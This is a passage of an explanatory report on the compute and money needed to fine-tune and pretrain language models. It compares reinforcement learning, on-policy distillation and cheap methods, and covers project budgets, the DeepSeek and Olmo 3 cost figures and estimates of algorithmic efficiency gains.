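| SimpleRL-Zoo | 32 billion | About 2,300 (H100) | Reported | $5,737 | 3.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | 3,800 (A100) | Reported | $4,500 | 5.7 |
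| Olmo 3 Think | 7 billion | 9,760 (H100) | Measured | Not given | 15 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 32 billion | 95,900 (H100) | Measured | Not given | 143 |
| STILL-3 | 1.5 billion | 1,200 (A100) | Estimated | $2,268 | 1.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7 billion | About 2,500 (H100) | Estimated | $6,300 | 3.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | About 41,000 (H100) | Estimated | $103,000 | 62 |

The hours marked "about" are the stated cost divided by $2.49, the hourly H100 price that Akgül and colleagues used. The Open-Reasoner-Zero figures are the least certain because its developers published no running times. Akgül and colleagues estimated them from the training scripts, using the middle of a plausible range. The $4,600 for General-Reasoner looks too high, since 1,536 hours at $2.49 cost about $3,800. DeepScaleR's developers reported the $4,500 figure, or $1.18 an hour. The same run would cost about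 $7,400 at the median A100 price in November 2026.

The rows in the last column are hard to compare because the GPU types differ. A server H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, but it reads its memory only about 1.6 times as fast, and memory speed matters more when a model is generating text. General-Reasoner's 2.3 weeks on H100s would probably become four to seven weeks on four A100s. DeepScaleR would then need about as much GPU time as General-Reasoner, and each would take a typical academic group more than a month of uninterrupted training.

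Model size is a poor guide to cost. DeepScaleR used about sixteen times as many GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model as SimpleRL-Zoo used to train a 7-billion-parameter one, and DeepScaleR's slower GPUs account for only part of the difference. DeepScaleR started from a distilled reasoning model, which writes long attempts, and raised the length limit during training. SimpleRL-Zoo ran only about 100 steps on a model that had not learned to reason at length.

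### Runs of 100,000 GPU-hours

Companies spend far more on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues, then mostly at Meta, report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning behind its R1-Zero model, on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Their own study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model on newer and faster GB200 chips. That run would take almost three years on four of those chips.

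They wanted to find out whether a short run can predict a long one. They found that the model's success rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's best method, B was about 2, so a run has made 50% of its gain at M, 80% at twice M and 94% at four times M. The last few points of performance are therefore very expensive. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the long run closely predicted performance over the other 50,000.

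Methods differed in their maximum gain as well as their speed, and some that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones. Small batches, for example, could be ahead early and then level off at a lower success rate. This is a problem for academics who want to develop new methods. Khatri and colleagues generally began fitting their curves after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because earlier results were too unstable, and a group with 672 A100-hours would stop well before that. Such a group could still use a method that someone else had tested at scale. It might also do better to use its hours on a larger model, since a mixture-of-experts model in the study overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

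### Distillation on the student's own outputs

A group with access to a stronger model can avoid much of this cost. In the distillation behind s1, the student copied solutions that the teacher had written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher calculates its own probabilities for the next token at each point. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets corrections on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's solutions.

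Reinforcement learning costs more than training with a teacher model because the student learns less from each attempt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning gives the student one score per attempt, however long the attempt is, while a teacher gives feedback on every token.

The best evidence comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report*, by Yang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba (2025). They took one 8-billion-parameter model, already distilled in the ordinary way, and used each method to train it further on mathematics and code.

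| | GPU-hours | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% |
| After on-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% |

The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts at each problem, so they are much less noisy than the single-run scores for s1. Distillation used 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many as reinforcement learning, and did better on every test in the comparison. On four GPUs, distillation would take under three weeks and reinforcement learning half a year, though the type of GPU is not given in the comparison.

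The method still depends on reinforcement learning, because Alibaba had used it to train the teachers, which were Qwen3 models with 32 and 235 billion parameters. The 1,800 hours do not include that training. A university can use such a teacher for free because Alibaba published the weights. It could not easily do the same with a closed model, because the method needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student chose, and commercial services generally don't provide them.

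Several 2026 studies used the method on academic-sized hardware. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) used one H100 for each run with Qwen3 models. The runs in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used two B200s and took about 14 minutes per step. Most of that time was still spent on writing attempts.

That study also tests a way to train a student without a stronger teacher. It guides an 8-billion-parameter student using the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Each step was 20% slower than in ordinary on-policy distillation. If the approach proves reliable, a group would have to pay for reinforcement learning only on a small model.

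### Training only where the model is uncertain

Akgül and colleagues at the University of Southern California and a US Army laboratory propose a cheaper method that needs no teacher. They first compared models token by token before and after reinforcement learning. The most probable next token differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. In nearly all of those cases, the new top token was already among the original model's five most probable, and on average it ranked about second.

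The changes were concentrated at positions where the original model had been uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high at the changed positions as at the others.

They also replaced the original model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and report that this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because both models always picked their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement makes the original model write out the trained model's answer. A second experiment is more informative. Swapping tokens only where the original model's entropy was high, without checking whether the models disagreed, still recovered most of the improvement.

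Their method, ReasonMaxxer, uses this pattern directly:

- The original model writes 20 attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems.
- The researchers keep 50 problems that it solved sometimes but not always, which leaves 1,000 attempts.
- At high-entropy tokens, training raises the probability of the tokens in correct attempts and lowers it for those in wrong ones, using the same advantage formula as GRPO.
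- At all other tokens, training holds the model close to its original behaviour.

The model generates its attempts only once, before training begins, so no GPUs sit idle waiting for new ones. Training then makes one pass through these attempts with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The next table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, with each method's cost in brackets.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
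|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200) | 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| 7 billion | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600) | 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| 32 billion | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737) | 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |

ReasonMaxxer's measured costs correspond to between 2 and 13 hours on a workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory, at $1.89 per hour. Training the smallest model on correct attempts alone raised its score on 500 competition problems from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method, which also learns from wrong attempts, raised it to 50.2%.

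However, some of the comparisons look unreliable. For DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, Akgül and colleagues report 43.6% on the 500 competition problems before training and 66.2% after ReasonMaxxer. Yang and colleagues measured 83.9% for the same model with no extra training. The lower starting score may come from the prompt, which asked a model that normally reasons at length for a concise solution. General-Reasoner's results are also odd. It scored 74.6% on the competition problems but only 5% on AMC 2023, another school mathematics contest. Part of ReasonMaxxer's advantage may therefore come from teaching models to finish and format their answers as the tests required.

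The tests also cover only mathematics, where a program can check the answer and the original model often succeeds by chance or after repeated attempts. Fifty problems and $5 may not do as much for programming, and are even less likely to for tasks that require using tools over many steps. At this price, though, a group can easily try the method before committing to a full reinforcement learning run.

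### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

ReasonMaxxer's developers think that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model could already produce. The main evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which counts the problems that models solved at least once in up to 1,024 attempts, a measure called pass@k. Models solved more problems on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts.

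Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since 1,024 random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right AIME answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and used programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

The Qwen3 comparison supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. With 64 attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 both before and after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after on-policy distillation. On AIME 2025, it solved 83.3% before and after reinforcement learning, and 86.7% after distillation. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation broadens what the model can do and reinforcement learning doesn't, but the difference is only one problem in each year's contest.

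The token-by-token evidence from Akgül and colleagues supports selection less than it appears to. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, reinforcement learning changed 2% of them, and the original model would have picked each of those ten tokens 30% of the time. The original model would make all ten choices about once in 170,000 attempts. Other wordings can lead to the same answer, so the real odds are better, but a series of individually plausible choices can still produce a solution the original model would almost never find.

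NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, which took 16,000 GPU-hours according to Khatri and colleagues. The ProRL team reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original. On some tests it rivalled larger models.

Both sides could be right about different tasks. Pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics, so a model may already have learned most of the methods needed for a contest, while ProRL's mixture probably included tasks that its small model had little earlier training on. Training length may also matter, though the Qwen3 run used about as many GPU-hours as ProRL and showed no gain at 64 attempts. Khatri and colleagues also did long runs, but they tracked the average success rate and not whether the model ever solved a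 given problem, so their results cannot settle the question.

For someone who only wants to use the model, the distinction often matters little. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useless to a person who cannot recognise the right answer, and raising that to one in two is a real improvement whether or not it counts as a new ability. The distinction matters more when planning a project. If ProRL is right, new abilities are possible, but they took the equivalent of 24 weeks on four GPUs for a very small model. A group with less time can first run its chosen model 64 times on each problem in a sample. If the model sometimes succeeds, a short run or a method like ReasonMaxxer could make it succeed more often. If it never does, the advantages will all be zero, and the group needs easier problems, a better base model or a teacher model.

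## What does a whole project cost?

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the standard job costs $9 to $21 with LoRA on a rented H100. That is a final-run cost, which means the computing cost of the one training run that produced the finished model. It is a fair way to compare training methods, but a group that budgets only for the final run will run out of money, because nobody knows in advance which run will be the final one. A project also pays, in money or in time, for:

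- the pretraining of the base model
- training examples from a teacher model
- trial runs to choose the settings and the data
- runs that crash or go wrong
- evaluation of every candidate model
- storage for data and saved models
- waiting for shared machines
- the people who do the work

### Costs outside the final run

The largest item, pretraining, is usually free to the group. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens, at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100. Even without interruptions, that takes about 214,000 GPU-hours. At November 2026's median price of $3.92 an hour, it would cost about $840,000, enough for 40,000 standard jobs at $21 each.

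Training examples can cost more than the training. *SearchSkill* (2026), which taught models to use search tools, spent $416 on 102 million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Supervised fine-tuning of its 7-billion-parameter model took 1.2 hours on four GPUs, which would cost less than $20 even at the H100 price. *R2-Write* (2026), a project on creative and other open-ended writing, spent $81 to have Anthropic's Claude write the scoring guidelines. Its supervised fine-tuning took 40 A100-hours, or about $78 at November's median price.

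Rented GPUs also cost money when they are not training. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) puts the GPU time allocated to the project at 1.5% to 13% more than the measured training time, in five small runs of 8 to 18 GPU-hours each. Storage matters less, at least with LoRA. Fifty adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 8 GB, compared with 800 GB for fifty fully fine-tuned copies.

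### Olmo 3: 56 days on 1,024 GPUs

Ettinger and colleagues think a single dollar figure doesn't adequately describe what it takes to train a model, so they published a timeline for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The project took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster with 1,024 H100s reserved for it. They estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At November 2026's median price, it would be $5.4 million.

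The table shows where the time went. Preference training, a later stage, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better answer more likely.

| Stage | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.5 | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on all 1,024 |
| Training on selected high-quality data | 1.5 | Two runs in parallel, then merging and evaluation |
| Training on long texts | 1 | One run, then merging and evaluation |
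| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | Four learning rates tried at once for 36 hours, then 12 hours of evaluation, merging and checks |
| Preference training | About 2 | 18 hours for a set of learning rates, plus delays from an unstable cluster |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | At least one day lost to stability problems |

Pretraining took about a quarter longer than expected from the model's training speed. The 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, so its 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. The GPUs assigned to pretraining provided about 977,000 GPU-hours over the 44.5 days. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the lost time to restarts after crashes and other engineering problems.

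Post-training took nine of the 56 days, or 16%, and much of that time went to experiments and evaluation. One supervised run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The whole supervised stage occupied the cluster for two days, or about 49,000 GPU-hours, so counting only one successful run would capture less than a fifth of the stage's compute. The team tried several settings at each stage because there is little theory for predicting which will work for a new base model, especially in reinforcement learning.

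Even the 56 days leave out most of the research, in which the team developed its methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before quickly applying them to the larger one. The $2.75 million also excludes the team's pay, and the paper has more than 60 authors. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour.

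### How people misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure is the $5.576 million it reported for training its V3 model. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining accounted for almost all of the total, and post-training for only $10,000. DeepSeek said the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and of experiments on the model's design, training methods and data.

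The number of GPU-hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The six-operation rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that run, or about 2.3 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pretraining, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.5 million with a different formula. These checks support the reported size of the final run, but they don't cover what DeepSeek spent on the work that led to it.

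Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of developing the model. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), it was one fiftieth of what comparable models cost. The gap in GPU-hours is smaller. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 2.788 million for V3 and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. But Llama is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and that is about eleven times as many as V3 uses. Most of the saving therefore came from V3's mixture-of-experts design.

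People were confused again in September 2025, when DeepSeek published the cost of R1. The updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The total consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only by reinforcement learning, $10,000 for creating training examples, and $82,000 for R1 itself.

ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared R1's $294,000 training cost with a 2024 projection by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. CTV News reported the figure alongside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But R1 started from V3's base model, so the $294,000 covers only the last part of the work. The base model cost roughly $6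 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The two figures add up to $5.87 million, which covers only the final runs and their data. It leaves out the experiments DeepSeek ran on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model before training R1. V3's total also leaves out the cost of training an earlier R1-series model, which supplied examples for V3's post-training.

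Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the whole programme cost. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, a range too wide to be very useful. The hardware gives a better sense of scale. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. If each cost $50,000 to install, which is Latent Space's estimate for an H100, the cluster was worth about $100 million. A competitor could have repeated the final run for $5.6 million only if it could rent such a cluster for two months and already knew exactly what to run.

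### CantoneseLLM v2: a university project

University projects have the same hidden costs on a smaller scale. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter dense model and the 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, to reason and answer in Cantonese. They first continued pretraining the models on 784 million tokens of mostly Chinese text, using TPUs, Google's AI chips. They got the models to follow instructions without any further training by adding the difference between the weights of Alibaba's chat and base versions to the weights of their own models. They ran the remaining stages on H100s.

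| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 103 TPU-hours | 199 TPU-hours |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47 GPU-hours | 107 GPU-hours |
| Preference training | 14 GPU-hours | 115 GPU-hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 441 GPU-hours | 1,256 GPU-hours |
| Failed reinforcement learning runs | – | 775 GPU-hours |

The successful GPU runs took 1,980 hours in total, and the failed runs added another 39%. All 2,755 hours would cost about $10,800 at November's median price. The first failed run reached a higher score on held-out problems, the usual measure of success, than any later run. But the model's answers were becoming less varied, and reinforcement learning needs variety to find better answers. The second run had the same problem, and the third ran out of memory after two steps.

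Cheng and colleagues experimented much more when computing was free. With TPU time donated by Google, they tried three training lengths for the smaller model and eight learning rates for the larger one. Based on the hours in the table, those runs took about 1,900 TPU-hours, six times as many as the two runs they kept. On the scarce GPUs, they ran each later stage once, apart from debugging, and did not try different settings.

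A quarter of the supervised fine-tuning examples for the 8-billion-parameter model contained no reasoning. After fine-tuning, the model left its reasoning blank in 64.5% of its answers, and its average benchmark score fell by 20.5 points. Another attempt would have taken only about 47 GPU-hours, but the team could not get the machine time. It went on to preference training, which recovered half of the lost points.

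Preference training also shows why a price in GPU-hours can mislead. The smaller model took 14 GPU-hours on one machine with four GPUs. The larger model ran out of memory on 16 GPUs, partly because this kind of training keeps two copies of the model, one that learns and one that stays fixed for comparison. It needed 32 GPUs for less than four hours. Renting them would cost about $450, but the team got that many on the university's shared cluster only once, on an unusually quiet day, and had to run its reinforcement learning on 16.

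Evaluation was also a substantial job. After supervised fine-tuning, the larger model generated 133 million tokens answering 31,126 benchmark prompts, three quarters as many as were in its fine-tuning data. A quarter of the answers reached the 16,384-token limit, mostly because the model got stuck in loops. The team evaluated both models after each stage. It also had a commercial model grade about 243,000 answers from each to create the preference data. Votee AI, where one of the researchers works, paid for this and for the university GPUs.

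### A budget for a small project

Suppose that a researcher wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on examples from a stronger model. The budget below uses November 2026 prices and these assumptions:

- The final run and all 50 trial runs use the full 100 million tokens. Each takes 5.4 H100-hours, at one sixth of peak speed, and costs $3.92 an hour.
- Failed runs and idle GPUs add half as much again. This combines the 39% lost to failures in the Cantonese project with the highest figure for idle time, 13%.
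- The researcher buys 100 million tokens at the price in *SearchSkill*, about $4.08 per million. The finished examples contain only 25 million, so this allows for prompts and rejected answers.
- Each of the 51 models spends one H100-hour answering test questions. A commercial model then grades the answers for $1.90, the price of one such test in *R2-Write*.
- The researcher works half-time for four months, about the median project length in the survey by Hao and colleagues. Employing this person full-time would cost $80,000 a year, including benefits.

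| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $20 | 0.1% |
| 50 trial runs | $1,060 | 7% |
| Failed runs and idle GPUs | $540 | 3% |
| Training data | $410 | 3% |
| Evaluation | $300 | 2% |
| Researcher's pay | $13,330 | 85% |
| Total | $15,660 | 100% |

Most of the budget goes to pay, and the whole project costs more than 700 times as much as the final run. The salary is the least certain assumption, since pay varies widely between countries, but if it were halved, pay would still be about three quarters of the total. Doubling GPU rental prices would raise the total by only 12%.

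A university group that has its own GPUs and already employs the researcher has to spend almost none of this, only about $500 for the training data and grading. The project still needs about 460 H100-hours of machine time, or a little over two weeks on four A100s, although the final run would take only a few hours on them.

Waiting for those machines can cost more than renting. If the researcher runs the trials in ten rounds and waits two working days for each, the queue adds 20 days. Half-time pay for those 20 days is about $3,500, while renting all the GPU time in the budget costs $1,820. The researcher can usually do other work while waiting, so renting is cheaper only if more than about half of the waiting time is wasted. Most academics in the Brown survey had no cloud budget and could not choose to rent.

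Computing costs more than pay when the runs are larger. With LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter model, the same 51 runs and failures would cost about $14,000, slightly more than the researcher's pay. A reinforcement learning run as long as General-Reasoner's would cost about $6,000, so three attempts would make GPUs the largest expense.

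## How fast is the cost of a given capability falling?

The prices so far are for late 2026. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance changes over time for two separate reasons, which a simple product keeps apart:

cost of a capability = price of a unit of compute × compute needed

The price of compute depends on the chips, rental rates and how fully the software uses the chips. The amount of compute needed depends on algorithmic efficiency, which improves when changes such as better model designs, better optimisers and cleaner data let a developer reach the same performance with less arithmetic. In 2026 the price of compute and the amount needed probably moved in opposite directions.

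### The price of a unit of compute

Hourly rents don't reflect how much more arithmetic newer chips can do per hour. At the median prices of November 2026, the same arithmetic cost about a third less on an H100 than on an A100, with both running at full speed. A group that switched from A100s to H100s during the year therefore probably paid less for its arithmetic at the end than at the start, even though H100 rents had risen by about 35%. A group can make that switch only once, and one that already used H100s paid more for the same arithmetic.

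### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The figure of about three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, with results on the same few collections of text. For each model they recorded the date, the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the loss. They then fitted an equation of this form:

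loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The first term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the second is the error due to limited data. The effective number of parameters is the actual number multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant annual rate, and the effective number of tokens is defined the same way. A 2023 model with a billion parameters therefore has more effective parameters than a 2015 model of the same size. The fitted growth rates are those that best explain why later models have a lower loss at the same size. Because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

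Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried about 90 versions of their equation, and combining the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months. But the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which corresponds to an annual gain of anywhere from 1.6-fold to more than 250-fold.

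The range is wide partly because developers trained bigger models and adopted better methods in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fit also includes better training text in algorithmic efficiency and leaves out improvements in fine-tuning. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period, but no two models in the data differ by nearly that much. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not good evidence that a very small model could now match a very large one.

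### Why the estimates disagree

Higher estimates appeared in December 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute where most of Ho's co-authors worked, reportedly put the gain at about six times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reportedly estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. Catching up should be faster because a latecomer can train on a stronger model's answers, as s1 did with Gemini's, and an estimate based only on the latecomer's compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

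Scale explains another part of the disagreement, because some improvements help only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The researchers undid later improvements one at a time, such as the choice of optimiser and the way the model keeps track of word order, and found that most cut compute by less than a factor of two.

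They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate the gap to about 350 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. Training models on more tokens for their size, which also matters more in large runs, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 per year.

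The gains were much smaller in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip capacity doubles every two years, implies a 32-fold increase over the same time.

The 350 figure is the least certain number here, since it extends results from tiny models to budgets many thousands of times larger, and nobody has tuned LSTMs at that scale. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at only about 7 times, with an interval of 3 to 46. But the gap did grow with scale in the experiments themselves, so a single yearly rate cannot describe runs of every size.

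Academics still get most of the benefit because they fine-tune weights that a developer pretrained at a scale where the large gains apply. Pretraining Pythia-6.9B, for example, took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is close to the 2023 budget in this calculation and thousands of times more than a fine-tuning run uses.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else. The models' efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It stays at about twice that of dense transformers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may be the effect of growing budgets.

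### Efficiency gains against rising rents

If efficiency triples in a year, the same capability needs a third of the compute. If rents rise 35% in that year, the cost becomes

1.35 ÷ 3 = 0.45

of what it was, so it still falls about 2.2 times. Rents would have to triple to cancel the gain. The table shows how much the answer depends on the estimate of efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | New cost of a $100 run if rents rise 35% |
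|---|---|---|
| 1.35 times | Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | $100 |
| 1.8 times | Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | $75 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 at the budgets of the time | $64 |
| 2.7 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | $50 |
| 3 times | The usual rounded figure | $45 |
| 6.3 times | Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | $21 |

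If efficiency improved by the 16 to 60 times reported for catching up, the $100 run would cost between $2 and $8. H200 rents reportedly rose by 160%, so a group that needs those GPUs would save only 13% even if efficiency tripled.

The cost of a given capability very probably fell in 2026, though perhaps by less than in a year of stable rental prices. The estimates in the table cover the years up to 2023, and progress that depends on a few big design changes may be uneven, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the gain was in 2026.

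### Repeating older pretraining runs on academic GPUs

Pretraining on a small budget is a useful test because the group has to pay for the whole training run. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long academics' GPUs would take to repeat the pretraining of several older models. They kept each model's original recipe, including the batch size and number of steps, and only looked for ways to run it faster. Any saving therefore comes from cheaper compute, through newer chips and better software, rather than from algorithmic efficiency.

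Some of the software changes, such as compiling the model into code that suits the GPU, have no drawback. Others, such as gradient checkpointing or splitting the model across GPUs, save memory but add work. Khandelwal and colleagues tried up to 22 combinations of these changes for each model and set of GPUs. They tested nearly 3,000 configurations in all, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Training Pythia-1B originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days (72 GPU-days) with the best settings. On average across all the models, the best settings on eight A100s needed a third of the original GPU time. The memory-saving methods often made training faster, even though each one adds work, because the freed memory allowed larger batches. Picking a combination of settings at random is risky, since the median one was 2.3 times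 slower than the best.

| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A6000s | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35 days | 26 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| Pythia-1B | 77 days | 40 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 days | 150 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 days | 819 days | 170 days | 69 days |

Khandelwal and colleagues projected these figures by timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying by the number of steps, so the figures leave out crashes and restarts like those that slowed Olmo 3. Even so, the better-equipped groups in their survey, which can use four GPUs for weeks, seem able to train a model with a billion parameters. With the purchase price spread over five years, one Pythia-1B run costs about $800 on A100s or $600 on H100s. But only 17% of the people surveyed did any pretraining, all of it on models with fewer than a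 billion parameters.

### Puro-2B

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University changed the recipe as well as the hardware. *Puro-2B* describes how they pretrained a dense model with about 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using RTX 5090s, Nvidia gaming cards with 32 GB of memory. The run used 24 cards for 10.4 days and then 96 cards for 7.2 days, a total of 22,514 GPU-hours, which they price at $6,891. It took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP by the six-operation rule, a third more than Pythia-6.9B.

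They estimate separately how much each part of the recipe saved.

| Change | Baseline | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 cards | Rented H200s | 2.8 times as much peak compute per dollar |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic | 1.34 times |
| MuonH optimiser | Muon optimiser | 1.19 times |
| Better data order | Random order | 1.65 times |
| Better data order and averaged weights | Random order | 2.40 times |

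The 8-bit saving comes from the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic. Each small block of numbers has its own scale, much as in QLoRA, while the more sensitive calculations stay at 16 or 32 bits. A 1.7-billion-parameter test model trained 1.36 times as fast this way. Its loss was slightly higher, equivalent to wasting 2% of the compute, so the net saving was a factor of 1.34.

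Muon is a newer alternative to the Adam optimizer. The MuonH version keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix constant, so the learning rate sets how large each step is relative to the weights. Luo and colleagues measured MuonH's advantage on models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Puro-2B was trained on about 700, so the 1.19 figure may not carry over exactly.

For the second phase of training, they sorted the text in each source from lowest to highest quality, where the source supplied scores. The learning rate usually shrinks towards the end of a run, so the model would have learned least from the best text. They therefore held the rate constant for the final stretch and averaged the weights of six saved versions.

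The 2.40 figure comes from a small improvement in scores. The new order and the averaging raised the model's mean score on 15 tests from 56.0 to 57.8. With random order, doubling the spending on the second phase added only about one point, so a gain of 1.8 points translates into a large estimated saving. According to the fitted curve, reaching 57.8 with random order would cost $16,550, but the largest such run cost about $6,900, so this estimate goes far beyond the data. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that some test questions may have been in the late training text. An advantage of between one and two points remained after further fine-tuning, which suggests that at least part of it is real.

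They also warn against multiplying the factors, because each has its own baseline. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the savings from each improvement predicted a total saving of a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved a factor of 7.9.

### How good is Puro-2B for the money?

Luo and colleagues ran the same tests on other small models and estimated what each would cost to train. The shorter Puro-2B run in the table used 0.9 trillion tokens in random order.

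| Model | Year | Mean of 15 tests | Mathematics and code | Reasoning and knowledge | Estimated pretraining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
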